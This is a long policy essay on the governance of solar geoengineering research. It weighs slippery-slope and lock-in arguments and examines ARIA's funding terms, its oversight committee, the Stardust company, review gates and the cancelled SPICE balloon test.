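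Hype can make a technology hard to abandon. If researchers promise too much, officials may treat a disappointing result as a delay and keep paying. In 1964 the US government began a programme to put an artificial heart into a patient by the end of the decade. Surgeons implanted the first permanent one in 1982, and the patient lived for 112 days.

Finally, research can lead to deployment through a series of changes that each look minor. The Predator drone began as an unarmed surveillance aircraft, which US forces flew over Bosnia in 1995. By 1999 engineers had fitted it with a laser that could guide other aircraft's bombs. They test-fired a missile from it in early 2001, and by October US forces were using the drone to attack targets in Afghanistan. Each change was a reasonable improvement to an existing machine. SAI could develop in the same way if experiments grew a little larger each year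 and nobody had to justify the total increase.

These examples show that research can create momentum towards deployment, but not how often it does, because anyone who looks for technologies that came into use this way will find some. They also suggest that this risk depends on the type of research. Cheaper equipment, sunk costs and small technical improvements matter more for engineering than for modelling, though a modelling study can still make SAI seem normal or give the researchers influence.

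### Slopes and lock-in

Momentum and lock-in do not always go together. Governments might choose SAI after a fair and well-informed debate, then find decades later that stopping would be too dangerous because of termination shock. They would be locked in without having been on a slippery slope. They might also drift into SAI with hardly any debate and give it up easily a year later.

The two problems need different safeguards. A review before each larger experiment can interrupt a slide towards deployment. To avoid lock-in, engineers and governments need to choose systems that they can easily shut down, and keep alternatives available while those systems are in use.

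However, lock-in can begin before anyone uses a technology. Britain and France's 1962 treaty to build Concorde had no provision for withdrawal. In 1964, before the aircraft had flown, a new British government wanted to cancel the project but feared that France would sue, and it carried on.

McKinnon is mainly concerned with lock-in that starts during research. She argues that adequate governance must be able to detect it and slow or stop it, if necessary by shutting down the research. The rules she describes range from those that encourage research to those that tightly restrict it. Governments could make SRM a priority for their research councils and demand little public consultation, or they could require the consent of everyone whom a large experiment might affect. She rejects any automatic exemption for early work, including modelling and laboratory experiments. But she does not call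 for a moratorium, and she sees the lack of established rules as a chance to build better institutions.

She bases this on a version of the precautionary principle that she takes from the philosopher Henry Shue. People should take precautions when:

- the possible losses are massive
- they understand well how the losses would come about, and the conditions for them are accumulating
- preventing the losses would not cost too much.

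A person can apply these conditions without an exact probability, by reasonably judging that a danger is above some minimum likelihood. McKinnon thinks climate change clearly meets them. SRM research might meet them too, if it locked governments into deployment and a war, sabotage or a natural disaster then stopped the cooling abruptly. In that case, she argues, the research could not count as a precaution against climate change.

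Shue's conditions fit climate change better than they fit research, because scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet far better than anyone understands how a modelling programme might lead to deployment. McKinnon accepts that whether research meets the conditions is an empirical question. She also thinks that not doing the research would mostly mean losing opportunities, and that this loss is far from excessive. People who expect the world to need SAI will disagree, because they think one of those opportunities is a way to prevent a catastrophe.

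Her practical demand, to watch for lock-in, is easier to accept than the argument behind it, because watching takes little effort and does not require anyone to prove that lock-in will happen. A funder could track patents, contracts that are expensive to leave, equipment useful only for deployment, and staff whose jobs depend on the next stage. It would also need the authority to act on what it found, and would have to get that authority before the programme gained powerful supporters.

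### What has happened so far

In *'Slippery slope' or 'uphill struggle'?* (2018), Rob Bellamy and Peter Healey report on a one-day workshop in London, where they asked 16 people from government, industry, universities and civil society to imagine how four climate technologies might develop over the next 20 years. They divided the participants into four groups, two of which considered stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI).

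Both groups expected research to continue, mostly on computer models and governance, but they foresaw many obstacles. One group thought SAI's problems were serious enough to rule it out and doubted that anyone would ever use it. The other thought more research would increase uncertainty rather than knowledge. From these scenarios and those for the other three technologies, Bellamy and Healey concluded that climate engineering faced an uphill struggle. They recommended that governments encourage research responsibly, but warned against dismissing the fear of a slippery slope.

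The workshop is modest evidence, since 16 people spent a day imagining the future and two of the four technologies remove carbon dioxide instead of reflecting sunlight. It also doesn't quite address Andow's concern, because slow progress due to a lack of money or international agreement doesn't mean that decision-makers are listening to moral objections. Some of the futures the SAI groups imagined are exactly what Andow's argument is about. In one, a small island state threatened by rising seas deploys SAI as an act of civil disobedience. One group also thought China could deploy it alone at short notice. Neither government would need momentum from a British research programme to deploy SAI, but either could use the findings.

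In *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* (2021), Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker examine what happened after earlier research, mainly on ocean fertilisation. When scientists proposed the method in 1988, it looked like a powerful remedy for global warming. Critics warned, as they now do about SAI, that field research would be the first step on a slippery slope to deployment. More than a dozen field experiments followed. They cast doubt on how much carbon the method would store and raised concerns about side effects, and policymakers and funders turned to other methods. In a survey that Bodansky and Parker cite, fewer than 10 per cent of experts who favour using several ways of removing carbon would include ocean fertilisation.

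The experience with ocean fertilisation is probably the best evidence that research can reduce the pressure to deploy. But ocean fertilisation worked poorly, and officials find it easy to give up something that doesn't work. SAI would very probably lower the average temperature. If research found that it worked well for most countries but badly for a few poor ones, the decision would be harder, and this experience doesn't show how governments would respond. The disappointing results also didn't persuade everyone, since the Haida village's project went ahead in 2012, after most of the experiments.

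Bodansky and Parker also point to Britain, where the Royal Society recommended in 2009 spending £100 million on climate engineering research. The government funded three projects on solar methods, which ended in 2014, and had not renewed them when Bodansky and Parker wrote in 2021. British emissions meanwhile fell by more than 30 per cent, although nobody knows how far they would have fallen without the research.

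British funding has since resumed, and ARIA's programme has a budget of more than half what the Royal Society recommended. The interruption shows that funding did not grow automatically, but also that a lull in funding can be temporary. ARIA's refusal to fund deployment is evidence against a simple slide from research to deployment, though private investment in SRM has grown outside ARIA's control. Research can also influence politics before anything is deployed. McLaren and Corry (2021), in *The politics and governance of research into solar geoengineering*, describe the research as already closely bound up with the emerging politics of the technology.

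The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for governments. Andow quotes its 2022 finding that there is "low agreement" on whether research and outdoor experiments will create a slippery slope, or whether effective regulation could come later. In the IPCC's vocabulary, this means that experts and published studies disagree, not that a slippery slope is unlikely. Andow objects that the panel assessed the wrong question because a precautionary argument needs only a credible threat. Experts who disagree about whether research will lead to deployment might still agree that it could.

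### Ignorance and desperate use

Stopping research does not stop deployment. Bodansky and Parker warn that if fears of a slippery slope to deployment prevent safe experiments, governments frightened by climate damage might deploy an untested technology because they have nothing better. Opponents had already forced the postponement of a flight over Sweden in 2021 for Harvard's planned SCoPEx experiment, although nobody thought it posed an environmental risk.

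This argument depends on how much research improves the eventual use and how much it raises the chance of use. Let pR be the chance that somebody deploys SAI if research goes ahead, and let vR be the expected value of that deployment compared with not deploying. Let pN and vN stand for the same things without research. If nothing else differs, research is the better choice when:

pR × vR > pN × vN

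In an example with invented numbers, deployment without research has a 10 per cent chance of happening (pN = 0.1) and is very harmful when it does (vN = −50), so the expected result is −5. Research makes deployment much less harmful (vR = −10). If research raises the chance of deployment (pR) to 30 per cent, the expected result improves to −3 and the research is worth doing, but at 60 per cent the expected result falls to −6. Research is not worth doing if pR exceeds 0.5.

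The break-even point changes a good deal with the value of informed deployment:

| Value of deployment with research (vR) | Research loses once pR exceeds |
|---|---|
| +20 | Never |
| −10 | 0.5 |
| −25 | 0.2 |
| −50 | 0.1 |
| −60 | About 0.08 |

In the last row, research makes deployment worse. McKinnon explains how this could happen. A ruthless government might use SAI to entrench an unjust distribution of power and resources, and a well-tested system would be more likely to work than an untested one. With these numbers, research would be a mistake even if it left the chance of deployment at 10 per cent.

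Institutional momentum affects vR as well as pR. The value of −10 could be the average of two equally likely outcomes, one where SAI turns out to be good (+20) and one where it turns out to be bad (−40). A government that deploys it in both cases gets the average. A government that acts on the evidence deploys it only in the good case, so vR becomes +20 and research is the better choice however likely deployment is. The value of research therefore depends heavily on whether anyone will act on the results.

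The calculation leaves out the cost of the research and any effect on emissions cuts. It also needs probabilities that nobody has, which is the main reason Andow does not rest his argument on such a calculation. He thinks people are not in a position to make this kind of overall judgement and probably never will be. Precautionary principles exist to guide decisions under such uncertainty. He also points out that if research were wrong only because of its expected harm, the length and shape of the slope from research to deployment would matter only through their effect on the probability of harm. He takes an example from the philosopher Hugh LaFollette, in which somebody causes an avalanche by setting off explosives above a village. Adding a month-long timer gives more opportunity for something to prevent the disaster, but it doesn't change what the person has done.

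But Andow's version does not entirely avoid the comparison. Severe warming and a desperate government deploying an untested technology are also credible threats of catastrophe. Someone who takes precautions against only one of these threats has decided, at least roughly, that it matters more than the others. Andow's argument is more useful for setting conditions on a research programme than for deciding whether there should be one.

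### Asteroid deflection

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that technology for protecting the Earth from asteroids is itself dangerous, because anyone who can reliably push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Far more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it, so someone misusing the technology would have many more to choose from than someone trying to prevent an impact. Sagan and Ostro supported searching for dangerous asteroids but warned against building deflection technology before anyone needed it.

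The simple argument against research fails for asteroid deflection. Its moral premise is that deployment would be wrong, but hardly anyone objects to deflecting an asteroid that is about to hit a city, so momentum towards that use would do no harm. The danger is that a hostile or careless government would use the same capability for another purpose. Andow's precautionary argument can still apply if the credible threat is misuse, but an approaching asteroid is also a credible threat.

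Part of the comparison is easier than it is for SAI, because astronomers can estimate the natural risk. An asteroid a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or about one chance in 5,000 per century. A deflection system that prevented every such impact would still make the world more dangerous if it raised the chance of an equally destructive deliberate impact by more than one in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have since found most near-Earth asteroids of this size and know of none that will hit within the next century. The remaining natural risk is smaller, so a smaller chance of misuse would outweigh the benefit.

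Nobody can estimate the chance of misuse nearly as well, though there are good reasons to think it is low. Moving an asteroid onto a collision course would take years and great precision, other countries could watch it happen and perhaps push the asteroid back, and a state able to do it would already have quicker weapons. But the break-even chance is so small that these reasons may not be enough to show that the chance of misuse is below it.

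Much of the useful research can be done without creating the dangerous capability. A telescope survey reduces the risk from unknown asteroids and gives people time to prepare. An attacker could use the catalogue to choose an asteroid but would still have no means of moving it. NASA went further in 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into an asteroid's small moon, which shortened the moon's orbit by about half an hour. The test was safe because NASA chose a pair of objects that posed no threat to the Earth, but what it learned about moving asteroids would apply to others.

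SAI research is harder to divide. Measuring particles in the stratosphere can help a government detect someone else's deployment, much as a telescope finds an asteroid, while building an aircraft to spread them supplies part of the means to deploy. A climate model can serve both purposes, because a government can use the same calculation to learn about the risks of SAI and to decide how much material to release.

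## Funding terms that pay for knowledge and exclude use

A funder can decide what its own money pays for, who may own the results, and when the payments end. Terms like these are easier to enforce than a treaty because a team that breaks them can lose its grant. However, they bind only the people who take the money, so a funder cannot stop a government from using a published climate model to plan a deployment.

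### The Oxford Principles

In 2009 a group of British academics led by Steve Rayner of Oxford University sent a parliamentary committee five principles for governing geoengineering. The committee endorsed them the following year, and they became known as the Oxford Principles:

- **Public good:** governments should regulate geoengineering in the public interest.
- **Public participation:** researchers should, wherever possible, notify and consult the people their work affects, and ideally obtain their consent beforehand.
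- **Disclosure:** researchers should reveal their plans and publish all their results, including negative ones.
- **Independent assessment:** a body separate from the researchers should assess the impacts of the research.
- **Governance before deployment:** rules and institutions should be in place before anyone decides to deploy.

Governance before deployment addresses the slide towards use most directly, but it applies only to the final decision on whether to deploy. Engineers could finish a cooling system while governments were still negotiating the rules, which would put pressure on the negotiators. Independent assessment can help earlier, because Rayner's group wanted assessors to consider lock-in and vested interests as well as environmental damage.

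Disclosure makes it harder for a team to oversell its successes, because it must also publish its failures, but it also gives the findings to anyone who wants to deploy the technique. Public participation lets people object to an experiment near their homes, though not necessarily to what somebody might later do with the results. Treating geoengineering as a public good still allows profit. Rayner's group thought companies could help deliver a technique efficiently as long as public bodies regulated it.

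Researchers can ignore these principles without penalty unless a funder writes them into a contract. ARIA came close to doing so in its September 2024 call for proposals, reproduced in its *Environmental Information Regulations 2004 (“EIR”) Request* (2026). The call closely follows the Oxford wording on consultation but omits the aim of obtaining consent. ARIA has since ruled out experiments that violate the Indigenous rights set out in a United Nations declaration, which restores that aim for Indigenous communities.

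### Exit ramps

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, proposed a national research programme in *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021). The programme was meant to inform policy without advancing a path to deployment. The Academies recommended spending $100 million to $200 million on it over five years, or $20 million to $40 million a year. Worldwide spending on SRM research averaged about $18 million a year between 2007 and 2025, based on POST's total.

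The National Academies would allow researchers to release material outdoors only if the experiment could provide critical observations that models, laboratory work and existing events such as volcanic eruptions could not. Researchers would also need a permit and an impact assessment. Similarly, the judges in the whaling case looked for evidence that Japan had considered non-lethal methods.

The report also called for exit ramps, which are conditions set in advance for ending all or part of a research programme. Examples included a finding that a technique is unlikely to work and a judgement that the research poses unacceptable physical, environmental, social or geopolitical risks.

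Exit ramps counter people's reluctance to abandon something they have paid for. A minister who wanted to cancel Concorde had to make the case for stopping, whereas an exit ramp would have required the programme's supporters to explain why its condition had not been met.

Some conditions are much easier to apply than others. Researchers can measure whether droplets grow too large to reflect sunlight efficiently, but whether a geopolitical risk is unacceptable is a matter of judgement, and people whose jobs depend on the programme will be inclined to accept the risk. A funder could make such a condition more precise by stating who decides and what evidence is enough. For example, it might stop paying for spraying equipment if two independent modelling groups found that SAI would reduce monsoon rainfall by more than a stated amount. Scientists could still dispute the models, but they would have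 agreed to the threshold before anyone knew which side it would favour.

Exit ramps can conflict with one of the main reasons for funding the research. If SAI proves dangerous, a government has more reason to learn how to detect it and what its effects would be, in case another country tries it. A sensible exit ramp would therefore stop funding development but continue funding monitoring. The engineers could then look for another funder.

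The US government did not adopt the proposal. In 2023 the White House published a research plan that Congress had requested, but said it had no plans for a comprehensive programme.

### What ARIA pays for

ARIA's £56.8 million, 22-team programme is the largest publicly disclosed attempt to apply such terms. In its 2024 call, ARIA said it would not fund deployment "or any demonstration beyond the approved experiments". It also excluded large-scale trials that run continuously or for long periods.

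Teams could apply for funding lasting anywhere from a few weeks to five years. ARIA reserved the right to fund only the first stages of a risky project and release more money later. Each team must agree on measurable targets and publish them, and ARIA can wind down a project that misses them. ARIA also said that ruling out an approach would count as a success, whether because the approach cannot work or because nobody can adequately contain its risks.

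These terms limit sunk costs, since ARIA never has to commit the full amount at the start. But teams can bid for more money during a project, including money to scale up. Promising results are therefore likely to attract more funding, and a larger project has more people with a stake in continuing it. The targets measure research progress, so a technique that works well but would be unjust to use could meet all of them.

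ARIA's claim that it funds no research to facilitate deployment is harder to defend than its refusal to fund deployment itself. In its 2024 call, ARIA complained that too little research had examined how any resulting technology might be scaled up. It asked teams proposing physical experiments to explain how the results would help confirm or rule out an approach on grounds such as practicality and scalability. People planning to use a technique need this information, as do people trying to rule it out.

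The planned experiment over the Great Barrier Reef shows the difficulty of paying for knowledge while excluding use. According to SRM360, two or three ships will spray seawater towards clouds in 2028 and 2029 to make the clouds more reflective, over areas of up to 10 by 10 kilometres. SRM360 lists the experiment as both scientific and engineering. The work began under an Australian government programme to help the reef adapt to warming, and ARIA describes it as a continuation of efforts to cool and shade the reef. Although ARIA is paying for an experiment, people who care about the reef have an obvious use for the result.

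### Limits on outdoor experiments

ARIA's 2024 call required experiments to use the smallest scale and shortest duration that would give a statistically reliable answer. Any disturbance they caused had to resemble something harmless that already happens, either naturally or through human activity. An independent expert would assess the risks beforehand and the impacts afterwards, and ARIA would publish both assessments.

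ARIA's current rules also prohibit the release of toxic materials and require that an experiment's effects disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. The looser 2024 wording also allowed effects that researchers could confine to a small area with very high certainty.

A release of SAI particles probably could not meet the 24-hour rule, because particles typically stay in the stratosphere for months or years. The rule therefore makes it very difficult for ARIA's experiments to grow into SAI deployment through small increases. ARIA's one outdoor experiment on SAI materials releases nothing.

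It constrains the other techniques less. The Arctic sea-ice experiment, described below, starts with 0.1 square kilometres and may grow five- to tenfold, to between 0.5 and 1 square kilometre, if local communities support it. Even then, it would cover a minute fraction of the Arctic Ocean.

The limits also don't stop outdoor experiments from coming to seem normal, and may even make that more likely. Symes wrote in April 2026 that the programme aims to set the "gold standard" for safety, responsibility and community engagement in the field. If it succeeds, well-run experiments will be easier to defend, although poorly run ones will look worse by comparison.

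### Open data and patents

In 2024, ARIA initially said it would not normally let teams patent inventions it had funded. It also planned to ask every team member to sign a public pledge not to seek patents on them.

The pledge the teams eventually signed is weaker. According to ARIA, teams may file patents but must let anyone use them for research free of charge. Anyone who uses a patent this way and then patents a further invention must offer it on the same terms. The free licence does not cover commercial development. Teams must also publish all their experimental data. Under ARIA's draft *Future Proofing our Climate and Weather Intellectual Property Pledge*, they also submit details of their patents to a repository.

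It is unclear which version protects better against deployment. A ban on patents removes one financial reason for researchers to want their technique used, but it leaves any company free to use the invention. A patent owner could block companies from using the invention for up to 20 years by refusing commercial licences. But the owner might instead sell those licences, which ARIA's summary of the pledge does not rule out, and would then profit from deployment.

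ARIA could get much of the benefit of both by having a public body own the patents and refuse to license them for deployment. This would restrain companies more than governments, which can usually override a patent in their own territory. Researchers' careers and reputations would still depend on the technique.

Open data has a similar drawback. It lets outsiders check a team's claims, which makes hype less effective, but it also lets them develop the technology more cheaply. The 2024 call allowed an exception where publication would probably cause public harm. If ARIA applied that exception to anything that might help somebody deploy the technology, it could withhold much of the evidence it says society needs.

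### An oversight committee without a veto

Jamieson worried that officials get expert advice from the same researchers who want a programme to continue. ARIA's chief executive has another source of expert advice in the agency's independent oversight committee. By August 2026 the committee had eight members, including specialists in climate science, law, ethics and Indigenous rights.

The committee reviews each proposed outdoor experiment for its scientific value, its risks, its wider social consequences, and the team's work with local people. Under ARIA's *Programme oversight and governance* (2025), the committee could refuse funding the first time a team applied, and the team then had to revise its plans. If the committee still objected, it could only recommend refusal. ARIA's current rules describe even the first refusal as a recommendation. The chief executive, who is accountable to Parliament,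 makes the decision.

The committee's main power is therefore publicity. ARIA must publish the committee's recommendation and the chief executive's reply before an experiment begins, and must explain any disagreement. Members may also criticise the decision in public. Ignoring strong objections would embarrass ARIA, but the chief executive can still go ahead.

ARIA's leadership also invited the members to join and pays them £575 a day for about one day a month, whatever they recommend. Some conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a small field. The programme funds the University of Leeds, where the committee's co-chair Piers Forster works, although he took no part in the proposals or the funding decisions.

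In a May 2025 note, the members of ARIA's Oversight Committee wrote, "We do not exist to legitimise this programme." They can withhold some legitimacy by refusing to endorse an experiment or by resigning. But a favourable recommendation from respected outsiders will make an experiment look more legitimate, whatever the members intend.

The committee's formal review also covers only outdoor experiments. The committee advised ARIA during project selection, but modelling and laboratory work do not go through the same approval process. McKinnon would object, because she thinks early work can also lead to lock-in.

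### The Arctic sea-ice decision

ARIA gave its first approval for an outdoor experiment to the Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice project, after the committee reviewed it. The University of Cambridge leads the project, which pumps seawater onto Arctic ice in winter so that it freezes and thickens the ice. Researchers want to know whether the thicker ice lasts longer into the summer. Two organisations, Real Ice and Arctic Reflections, do the fieldwork near Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq in northern Canada.

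On 9 December 2025, ARIA's Exploring Climate Cooling Oversight Committee (2025) recommended that ARIA approve the funding on two conditions. ARIA had to confirm that the project complied with the law and respected Indigenous rights, and the teams had to continue working with local communities.

In its other recommendations, the committee went further and asked ARIA itself to make its "best effort" to obtain consent from the Inuit Circumpolar Council and Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, which represent Inuit internationally and across Canada. If they had not consented by the time the experiments were due to start, the committee said ARIA "could consider postponing" them.

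The committee's reason was that the people doing the research hoped to see the technique used. Real Ice says on its website that its mission is to "prove and scale" methods of restoring sea ice. The Centre for Climate Repair at Cambridge, also part of the project, describes research on projects that could be "rolled out at scale within the next 5-10 years". The committee accepted that the experiments were small and that ARIA had distinguished them from deployment. But it thought the experiments might be a first step towards larger interventions, which could affect Inuit far beyond the two communities.

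Ilan Gur, ARIA's chief executive at the time, replied nine days later in ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025). In his letter, he approved the funding without mentioning postponement and required an independent legal assessment. He was satisfied that the two local communities had given free, prior and informed consent, and he told staff to make their very best efforts to consult the two larger Inuit bodies before the experiments began, with the aim of building consent over time.

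Gur therefore accepted the committee's conditions. The committee had also called for ARIA to seek the larger bodies' consent before the experiments started, but Gur replaced this with consultation. The committee had only suggested that ARIA consider a delay, so this was not a clear rejection of its advice. But waiting for consent might have held up the experiments, and consultation could not. ARIA (2026) announced the approval on 8 January, and fieldwork started that month, so staff had only a few weeks around Christmas and the New Year to consult.

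The committee had found a weakness in ARIA's terms, which is that ARIA can refuse to pay for deployment and still fund organisations that hope to deploy. The committee asked the teams to be open about their ambitions, and Gur told them to communicate the project's wider context, but neither asked them to give up those ambitions. Openness helps outsiders judge the research, but it doesn't remove the teams' reasons for wanting to continue.

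In April 2026 ARIA reported that a Canadian law firm, Willms & Shier, had concluded that the project had every permit it needed for the 2026 season and had engaged with the local Inuit community. By June the project had completed its first year of testing, and ARIA said it was still the only ARIA-funded experiment to have gone outdoors. No British experiment had approval in April. One team hopes to electrically charge fog droplets in the winter of 2027, and the British seawater-spray tests will not begin before 2028.

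ARIA has yet to show what it would do if the committee firmly opposed an experiment that its own staff wanted.

### Money from elsewhere

Researchers with other funding don't have to accept ARIA's terms. According to POST, SRM research received about $340 million worldwide between 2007 and 2025, of which about $170 million was public. Commercial and philanthropic sources provided more than $60 million in 2025 alone, over a third of all the non-public money since 2007.

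Philanthropists can impose terms like ARIA's because they do not need a financial return. Venture investors can agree to publication and independent testing, but excluding use would remove their main way of getting their money back.

Stardust had announced $60 million of venture capital by February 2026, but Young (2026) reports a total of $75 million in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*. At recent exchange rates, the higher figure is about the same as the budget of ARIA's whole cooling programme, which is divided among 22 teams, while Stardust is developing one technology.

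Stardust argues that governments may need a better option than the sulphate particles that most SAI research has studied. Sulphate could damage the ozone layer and add to air pollution, and Stardust's chief executive, Yedvab, does not consider it safe or responsible. The company says its own particle is chemically inert in the stratosphere and safe for people and ecosystems. In a story carried by LatestLY, Yedvab told reporters that governments would decide on any demonstrations or deployment. He also said the company would work only with governments whose regulations met high global standards, and that its lobbying informed policymakers about the need for oversight.

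This argument is partly persuasive, because if a frightened government is going to deploy something, a well-tested particle would probably do less harm than a hastily chosen one. ARIA's terms prevent it from developing a finished system, so anyone who wants one ready in ten years has to find funding elsewhere.

Critics doubt that a company should do it. Cynthia Scharf of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, worries about private money that is "not accountable to anyone" and could far exceed what governments have spent. Keith questions the safety claim, because a particle that is harmless in the stratosphere may have changed by the time it reaches the lower atmosphere. In February 2026 the company had not disclosed what its particle was made of, so outsiders could not check whether it was safe. Yedvab said the company would begin publishing research that year.

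Yedvab's promise to leave the decision to governments addresses the fear that Stardust will cool the planet on its own authority, but not the fear of institutional momentum. A company with one main technology and investors to repay has a strong incentive to persuade governments that they need that technology. Stardust would also decide for itself whether its own customers had adequate regulations.

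ARIA's terms cannot remove this pressure, but its research might help governments resist the pressure. One ARIA team is testing how limestone and other minerals change in the stratosphere. If such materials deteriorate there, officials will have reason to question Stardust's particle more closely.

### The field in late 2026

In October 2026 the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy organised a three-day summit in Reykjavik on deliberately intervening in the climate, attended by more than 250 people from six continents. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that is becoming more public but remains deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed a call to end public funding for developing solar geoengineering. Ending public funding alone would remove the money that is easiest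 to attach terms like ARIA's to, and leave private investment untouched.

Lazard (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment collection *Planetary Power*, finds that states and companies increasingly appear to want a strategic edge from these technologies, beyond any climate benefit. A state with that aim would have little reason to support a rule against deployment.

ARIA-funded researchers saw something similar when they asked 35 academics, policy experts and others to play governments and other actors in three crisis simulations. None of the three groups agreed on a framework for governing SAI. ARIA reported in November that players representing states protected their own experiments by exploiting the lack of agreement on where research ends. Simulations are weak evidence of what real governments would do, but the tactic is obvious. ARIA's distinction between research and deployment restrains ARIA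 because ARIA accepts it, but another government could call a much larger project research and cite ARIA's programme as a precedent.

Selling cooling credits to the public has so far created little commercial pressure to deploy, but a single government contract with Stardust could create far more. Make Sunsets, which sells credits for its balloon launches, took in $32,265 in October, its first profitable month, and $10,328 in November. The company had about $527,000 in cash and expected it to last 13 months, according to Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets* (2026), which notes that nobody has independently audited the figures.

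Some organisations hope to extend terms like ARIA's to people who don't take public money. CEEW, an Indian think tank whose chief executive sits on ARIA's committee, has announced a voluntary platform with several partners. Researchers would use it to disclose their plans and funding sources, and could ask for independent scientific review. This would make vested interests easier to see, but a company that wanted to hide its interests could choose not to join.

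The *Workshop Report* from Reflective, a non-profit that supports research on reflecting sunlight, suggests that companies could pledge not to enforce their patents against researchers. It also suggests that public bodies could arrange independent assessments and publish a list of the technical characteristics a cooling technology should have. Such a list might steer companies away from dangerous materials. But companies would also learn from it what to build, and investors might take it as a sign that governments intended to buy the technology.

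Governments have some leverage over Stardust because they are its intended customers. They could announce that they will not consider any particle unless the company has published its composition and let independent scientists test it. Stardust would then have a financial reason to accept terms that no grant can impose on it. But the announcement would need careful wording, because setting conditions for a purchase implies that the government might buy.

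## Review gates between one stage and the next

A funder writes its terms at the start of a project, when it knows least about how the work will turn out. Stage gates let the funder make further decisions as the work proceeds. It divides the project into stages, and the team must pass a review before moving to a larger or riskier stage.

The idea comes from business, where Robert Cooper, a Canadian management scholar, promoted stage gates in the 1980s as a way to drop weak products early and get good ones to market faster. Managers at each gate could approve the next stage, end the project, put it on hold or send it back for more work. Unlike Cooper's companies, people who worry about institutional momentum need a reviewer who is willing to stop a project that works.

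### Votes and silence

Reviewers can be the team's own managers, the funder's staff or outsiders, and their verdict can be binding or advisory. Callies points out that a regulator can also adjust how many reviewers must agree, and he suggests a majority, a supermajority or a unanimous vote.

The choice matters a good deal. Suppose a panel has five members who judge independently. Each has an 80 per cent chance of approving a project that ought to go ahead and a 30 per cent chance of approving one that ought to stop. With these invented numbers, the panel behaves as follows:

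| Votes needed | Chance of passing a good project | Chance of passing a bad project |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.2% |

Requiring unanimous approval stops nearly every bad project in the table, but also two thirds of the good ones. Real reviewers read the same documents and often trained in the same field, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Unanimity therefore protects people less than the table's figures imply.

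A gate also needs a rule for what happens if the reviewers say nothing. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people may begin 30 days after applying unless the regulator objects, but it can't sell the drug without explicit approval. Requiring approval is safer, but it lets reviewers end a project by delay, without giving reasons or even reaching a decision.

### SPICE

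The British project SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) had a £1.6 million grant, mostly for computer and laboratory work. It also planned one outdoor test, in October 2011 at a disused airfield in Norfolk. Engineers would have used a tethered balloon to lift a hose one kilometre, pumped 150 litres of water up it, and watched how the balloon and tether moved in the wind. A real system would need to reach about 20 kilometres.

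The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public body that managed the grant, put a gate in front of the test. An independent panel of scientists and social scientists asked whether the team had:

- identified the risks and reduced them to an acceptable level
- complied with the relevant regulations
- explained the nature and purpose of the project clearly to the public
- described possible applications and impacts, and arranged to keep them under review
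- found ways to learn what the public and other interested groups thought.

Only the first two of these criteria concern safety and law. The panel met in June 2011 and was satisfied on both, but asked for more work on the other three. In September EPSRC postponed the test. More than 50 campaign groups signed an open letter demanding an end to it.

The balloon test never passed its review gate. Hugh Hunt, the Cambridge engineer in charge of the balloon work, explained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012) that the team could not spend EPSRC's money on the test without its approval. "They've taken a very long time and we've decided we've had enough of waiting," he said. The balloon results would also have become less useful as the rest of the project neared its end, so Matt Watson, who led SPICE, thought that postponing the test again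 would in practice mean cancelling it. In May 2012 the project's partners agreed to cancel the test. Hunt's group flew kites instead, without water, and nearly all the other work continued.

Watson's main reasons for the decision were that there were no international rules for this kind of research and that he personally felt it was too early to demonstrate the technology. Many of his colleagues disagreed about the timing, arguing that aircraft could already carry sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, so a hose and a balloon would hardly bring deployment closer.

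His other reason was a patent application. Scientific American's *Canceled* reports that Hunt and Peter Davidson, a consultant who had advised the workshop where SPICE began, had applied to patent a way of carrying particles into the stratosphere by balloon or airship. The Conversation reports that the funders knew of the application before they awarded the grant, though some later accounts call it undisclosed. Watson said the team learned the details only a year into the project. The application predated an agreement among SPICE's members not to profit from their results. Hunt said any income would go to charity and that he would be more afraid of an oil company holding the patent.

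None of the panel's five questions was about money. But the delay gave the patent time to become an issue. If the test had gone ahead on schedule, it might have been over before most of the team knew the details. In *The Missing Pieces of Geoengineering Research Governance*, Lin (2016) thinks the patent mattered less than the fear that the test showed a growing commitment to deployment. A physically larger experiment on basic atmospheric chemistry might have caused less trouble.

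### What the cancellation did to later research

In *Geoengineering Tensions*, the philosopher of science Adrian Currie argues that the damage from the cancellation went beyond the loss of one balloon flight. Scientists compete for publications, jobs and grants, and they and their funders have to predict which subjects will succeed. When a well-funded and respected project cancels a harmless test, others may conclude that the subject is unlikely to succeed.

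The field already had drawbacks for an ambitious researcher. Field tests are expensive and may fail, and because the work crosses several disciplines, a hiring committee may give a young chemist or engineer little credit for it. Consultation slows the work further, and rules that require researchers to share everything can reduce the advantage of making a discovery. Currie expects such pressures to narrow the range of people who do the research, even if they do not end it. This could make institutional momentum worse, because the researchers least discouraged by public objections may also be the most committed to the technology.

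His historical evidence is thin. He observes that more than six years passed without a field experiment in aerosol spraying and suggests that SPICE may be partly to blame, but nobody knows how many experiments there would have been without it. Projects without gates can also frighten funders. Lin reports that the Haida village's iron dumping, which no scientific funder had reviewed, made funders more reluctant to support even basic research.

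Currie's other, stronger argument is that most of the fear is about what governments and companies will do once the technology seems available, and a gate controls only the scientists. Scientists can't ensure that their research stays separate from deployment, even if they insist that it is. He would rather link research to spending on emissions cuts and to progress on international agreements. He would keep review, but he thinks funders should offer scientists some new form of professional credit to make up for its burdens.

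### SCoPEx

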